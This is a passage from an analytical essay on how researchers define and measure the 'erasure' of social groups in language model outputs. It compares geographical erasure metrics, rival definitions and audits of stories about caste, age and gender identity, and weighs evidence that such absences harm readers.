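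The case for erasure is strongest for caste, because the hierarchy is well documented and the missing groups are the ones it ranks lowest. For non-binary people, the de-emphasis itself is less certain, because the coding rule missed anyone whom a biography called "they" without using the word "non-binary". In the ageing study, the missing characters are middle-aged. Prejudice against the old is a reason to worry about missing 70-year-olds, but leaving out a woman of 50 doesn't obviously continue it. Unless somebody can point to a relevant history, such as writers neglecting women over 40, the shortage of middle-aged characters is an omission rather than erasure.

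This reliance on history could work against the most neglected groups, because a group might not qualify as erased if nobody has recorded its exclusion. Vassel and colleagues describe the research on how erasure affects Native Americans as scant, and Shieh and colleagues note that studies of bias often leave out small populations. Liu and colleagues partly address this problem by also accepting past behaviour by language systems as a background condition. Repeated audits that find the same group missing could supply some of the history.

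### Nine papers and an unstated alternative

Liu and colleagues used their definition to review nine papers about erasure in language technology, which they found by searching two archives for words beginning with "eras". Most of the papers look for a pattern across many outputs. Many mention unequal power without specifying which groups it divides, and few describe what a better output would be, so the reviewers often had to guess.

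It can be hard to describe how a model should answer instead. In one of the nine papers, Mollema objects that ChatGPT answers questions such as "What gives life to the body?" only in terms of Western thought. Mollema does not want it to default to Akan philosophy, from West Africa, either, and leaves open how it should answer.

The conclusion drawn from a presence count can reverse depending on which stories are used for comparison. When Seth and colleagues asked for "another" story, the share of Scheduled Castes rose to about 14%. The group is still de-emphasized relative to stories that match the population, where its share would be about 20%, but it may not be relative to stories in which it merely appears regularly.

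### Countries that models rarely mention

The review's most detailed criticism is of *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023), the paper with the most exact measure. It compares the probability that language models give each country's name after a phrase such as "I live in" with that country's share of the world's English speakers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

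A country counts as erased if:

True share ÷ predicted share > 3

This is the same as a representation ratio below one-third. A second formula measures how severe the erasure is overall:

Erasure score = sum over erased countries of true share × ln(true share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose one country has 10% of English speakers and a predicted share of 2%, while another has 0.1% and a predicted share of 0.01%. The first adds 0.10 × ln 5 = 0.16 to the score. The second adds 0.001 × ln 10 = 0.002, although its ratio is worse. A country with a true share of 30% and a predicted share of 11% is underpredicted by 19 percentage points, but it adds nothing because its ratio is just below 3.

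The researchers tested ten models with 955 versions of the prompt. Of the 127 countries, 22 were erased by at least one model. All ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda.

Liu and colleagues ask why these probabilities should match the number of English speakers, when they could equally be expected to match the home countries of the model's users. It is also unclear whether the measure concerns the erasure of Pakistan or of English speakers who live there. Schwöbel and colleagues chose English speakers because the models learned from English text, and an English "I live in" is more likely to come from a country where people speak English. That explains why they didn't count everyone, but not why a departure from those numbers is harmful. They mention that scholars study erasure in the context of imperialism but don't connect this to their results. The connection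 would not be hard to make, since Britain once ruled four of the five countries that every model erased.

The paper's results show that the erasure score depends heavily on the base knowledge. For GPT-NeoX, a model whose training text is public, the score was 0.46 against the number of English speakers but only 0.08 against how often the training text mentions each country. GPT-NeoX therefore erases several countries if a model should reflect the world, but hardly any if it only has to reflect what people have written.

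The threshold of 3 has no moral basis either. Schwöbel and colleagues chose it because it gives a score close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all the countries. They mention that 1.25 would follow from an American guideline on hiring discrimination. In the American stories of 2023, the median ratios for groups other than White people ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. All of those medians would count as erasure with a threshold of 1.25. With a threshold of 3, the median of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders would not, even though no story describes a character as a Pacific Islander.

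### Rival definitions

The framework in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) defines erasure as a lack of adequate representation of a group's members, whether intentional or not. It calls for "coverage" that does not depend on a group's size. For example, a model should represent female surgeons because they exist, even if there are fewer of them than male surgeons in the United States. By this standard, a proportional count can still amount to erasure if the group is very small, but the paper does not say how many appearances would be adequate.

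*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* treats a model's output as an action, in the way that saying "Can you pass the salt?" is making a request. An erasing act takes power from a group by making a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, for example by denying that bisexuality is real or claiming that two groups are basically the same. This definition lets a reader point to the offending sentence, which is impossible when the problem is that a group never appears. The taxonomy does list failing to recognize a group as an erasing act, but it concerns particular behaviours, and the paper says it would need adapting for other approaches, such as comparing distributions. Liu and colleagues suggest that, by this definition, an empty reply might be better than one that denies a group's existence, although both would be absences in a presence count.

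Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, distinguish two kinds of omission. In the first, a system does not represent a group at all. They reserve the word "erasure" for the second, in which a system gives a group the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, so that the group's own distinctive features disappear. Depicting a Muslim wedding with Hindu rites would be erasure in this sense, but leaving Muslim weddings out of a set of stories would not.

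Their own example of erasure is a lack of image labels for non-binary people. This lack leads directly to wrong labels, because a tagging system that has only "man" and "woman" will give a non-binary person one of them. Stories are different, because a model that never writes about non-binary people need not mislabel anybody.

The next table applies the five definitions to three findings. Schwöbel and colleagues write that their method also works for attributes such as religion and age, so the first row uses their threshold.

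| Definition | No Muslim weddings in stories set in Uttar Pradesh | 70% tribal characters in Odisha's death stories, but no tribe named | 6% of main characters aged 40–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwöbel and colleagues | Erasure: 0% against 19% | Not erasure: 70% against 22% | Erasure: 6% against about 33% |
| Dev and colleagues | Erasure | Probably, because the tribes' actual diversity is missing | Doubtful, because the middle-aged are not clearly a subordinate group |
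| Speech act taxonomy | Unclear, because no single story denies anything | Probably, because the stories merge separate groups | Unclear, for the same reason as the weddings |
| Engelmann and Susser | A different kind of omission | Only if the details come from another group | A different kind of omission |
| Liu and colleagues | Erasure, given a history of discrimination | Erasure, if the better alternative names real tribes | Not without a relevant history |

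The missing Muslim weddings are clearly erasure under the first definition but fall outside the fourth, although nobody disputes the count. The tribal characters show the opposite problem, because a model would pass a threshold on the count yet be at fault under several of the other definitions. A researcher who reports "erasure" without defining it therefore tells readers very little about what happened in the stories.

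### Whether one story can erase a group

Most researchers look for erasure in distributions across many stories, which makes sense for open-ended stories because a 100-word story about one student must leave out nearly every group in the country. If the student is called Sarah, the story can't be faulted for not making her a Muslim or a pensioner, because nothing in the prompt led readers to expect either.

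Liu and colleagues nevertheless encourage researchers to look for erasure in single outputs. In an example from social media, somebody asked Claude and ChatGPT to name three female researchers in deep learning, and both lists included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. His name took a place that should have gone to a woman, in a field where women have long been overlooked. One answer is enough to show erasure here because the request was specifically for women.

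A story can create a similar expectation. A story about the campaign for women's votes that never mentions women would hide what the campaign was about. Katzman and colleagues give a similar example for photographs, in which a system tags a picture of marching suffragists only as "people", "walking" and "street". A refusal can also erase a group, as when GPT-SW3 replied that non-binary people are not real. The speech act taxonomy can easily classify that reply, whereas a presence count would record it only as one more missing story.

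A single long story may have enough characters to compare with the population it depicts. Suppose a novel set in an office in Uttar Pradesh has 20 characters whose religion is clear. If they were a random sample of the state's people, about 19% of whom are Muslim, the chance that none would be Muslim would be 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5%. In a novel about a single family, the same absence would mean little, because relatives usually share a religion.

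An individual reader of short stories can't tell whether a model omits a small group or represents it proportionally. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a child who asks a proportional model for five stories has a 95% chance of meeting none of its members. Any harm from underrepresenting the group must therefore build up over many stories and readers. Dev and colleagues similarly write that the impact of erasure is more apparent at the level of distributions.

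### Evidence of harm to readers

Much of the evidence of harm in the story audits comes from research on stereotype threat. Vassel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed women words such as "dress" and "lipstick" too briefly for them to notice. The women then said they preferred the arts to mathematics, which they did not do after seeing words such as "suit" and "razor". In another experiment, Asian American women did better on a mathematics test when reminded of their Asian identity and worse when reminded of their gender.

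All of these effects depend on a cue that the person sees. Shieh and colleagues explicitly connect the generated stories to such experiments by listing names and pronouns from the stories next to words from the experiments. That supports an argument about portrayal, because a story in which Maria struggles contains both a cue to her identity and a stereotype. But this research gives no reason to expect harm from a story without any Latino character, since the cue and the stereotype are both missing.

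Experiments on word cues seem to be a poor guide to the effect of whole stories. The words that researchers used to remind women of their gender included "she", "her" and "woman", which also appear in a story about a brilliant female engineer. If such words were harmful in themselves, stories with fewer women would be safer, a conclusion few people would accept. Psychologists have also had difficulty replicating many experiments of this kind.

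Some evidence concerns absence more directly. Vassel and colleagues cite research on biology courses that present sex as strictly binary, in which queer students felt erased, had a weaker sense of belonging and were less likely to continue in the subject. They also cite a study that linked the erasure of Native Americans to a weaker sense of self and of academic belonging among Native American learners. Both findings involve portrayal as well as absence. A course that presents sex as binary leaves some people out, but it also teaches a claim about people. Vassel and colleagues cite the second study while discussing stories that present successful Native American students as rare exceptions. They conclude that the psychological effects of erasure remain underexplored.

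The television research by Tukachinsky and colleagues can't establish the cause, but it suggests that a group's absence may also affect the attitudes of people outside the group. Stereotype threat does not cover this effect.

A group's absence from stories may also harm it without affecting any reader's feelings or test scores. Engelmann and Susser describe this harm as a loss of equal standing. They draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets all its adult members deal with one another as peers. Cultural habits can prevent this by exaggerating a group's difference or failing to acknowledge what is distinctive about it. On this view, a group can suffer an injustice even if its members never use a language model, because other people learn from the stories who counts as an ordinary student or neighbour.

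Not every low count is unjust by this standard. Engelmann and Susser argue that an inaccurate portrayal is unjust only if it contributes to a group's lower status, and that an accurate one can be unjust for the same reason. For example, image searches for doctors once returned mostly men, which was roughly accurate, but Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing more women than would be statistically accurate. They think the public should settle such questions by debate, because no formula can. A researcher who finds a low count therefore also needs to argue separately that it contributes to the group's lower status.

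Low counts may also lead to erasure through future models. Schwöbel and colleagues warn that generated text returns to the internet and becomes training material, so a group missing from today's stories may be even rarer in future ones. They found that countries' probabilities closely follow how often the training text mentions them, which supports one step of this argument. Their experiments did not address how much the returning stories would change the balance of the training text.

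Greater visibility can also cause harm. Katzman and colleagues note that labelling people in photographs as members of a group can expose them to surveillance or violence. Invented characters don't face that danger, so it is a weaker reason to leave groups out of fiction than to leave labels off photographs.

An experiment could separate the effect of absence from that of portrayal. One set of readers would get 20 stories with no members of a particular group. A second set would get the same plots with several members of the group as ordinary main characters, and a third would get the same plots with the same number of members, cast as people who need rescue. Researchers would then measure readers' sense of belonging if they are from the group, and their attitudes toward the group if they are not. A difference between the first and second sets would be evidence about absence, and a difference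 between the second and third would be evidence about portrayal.
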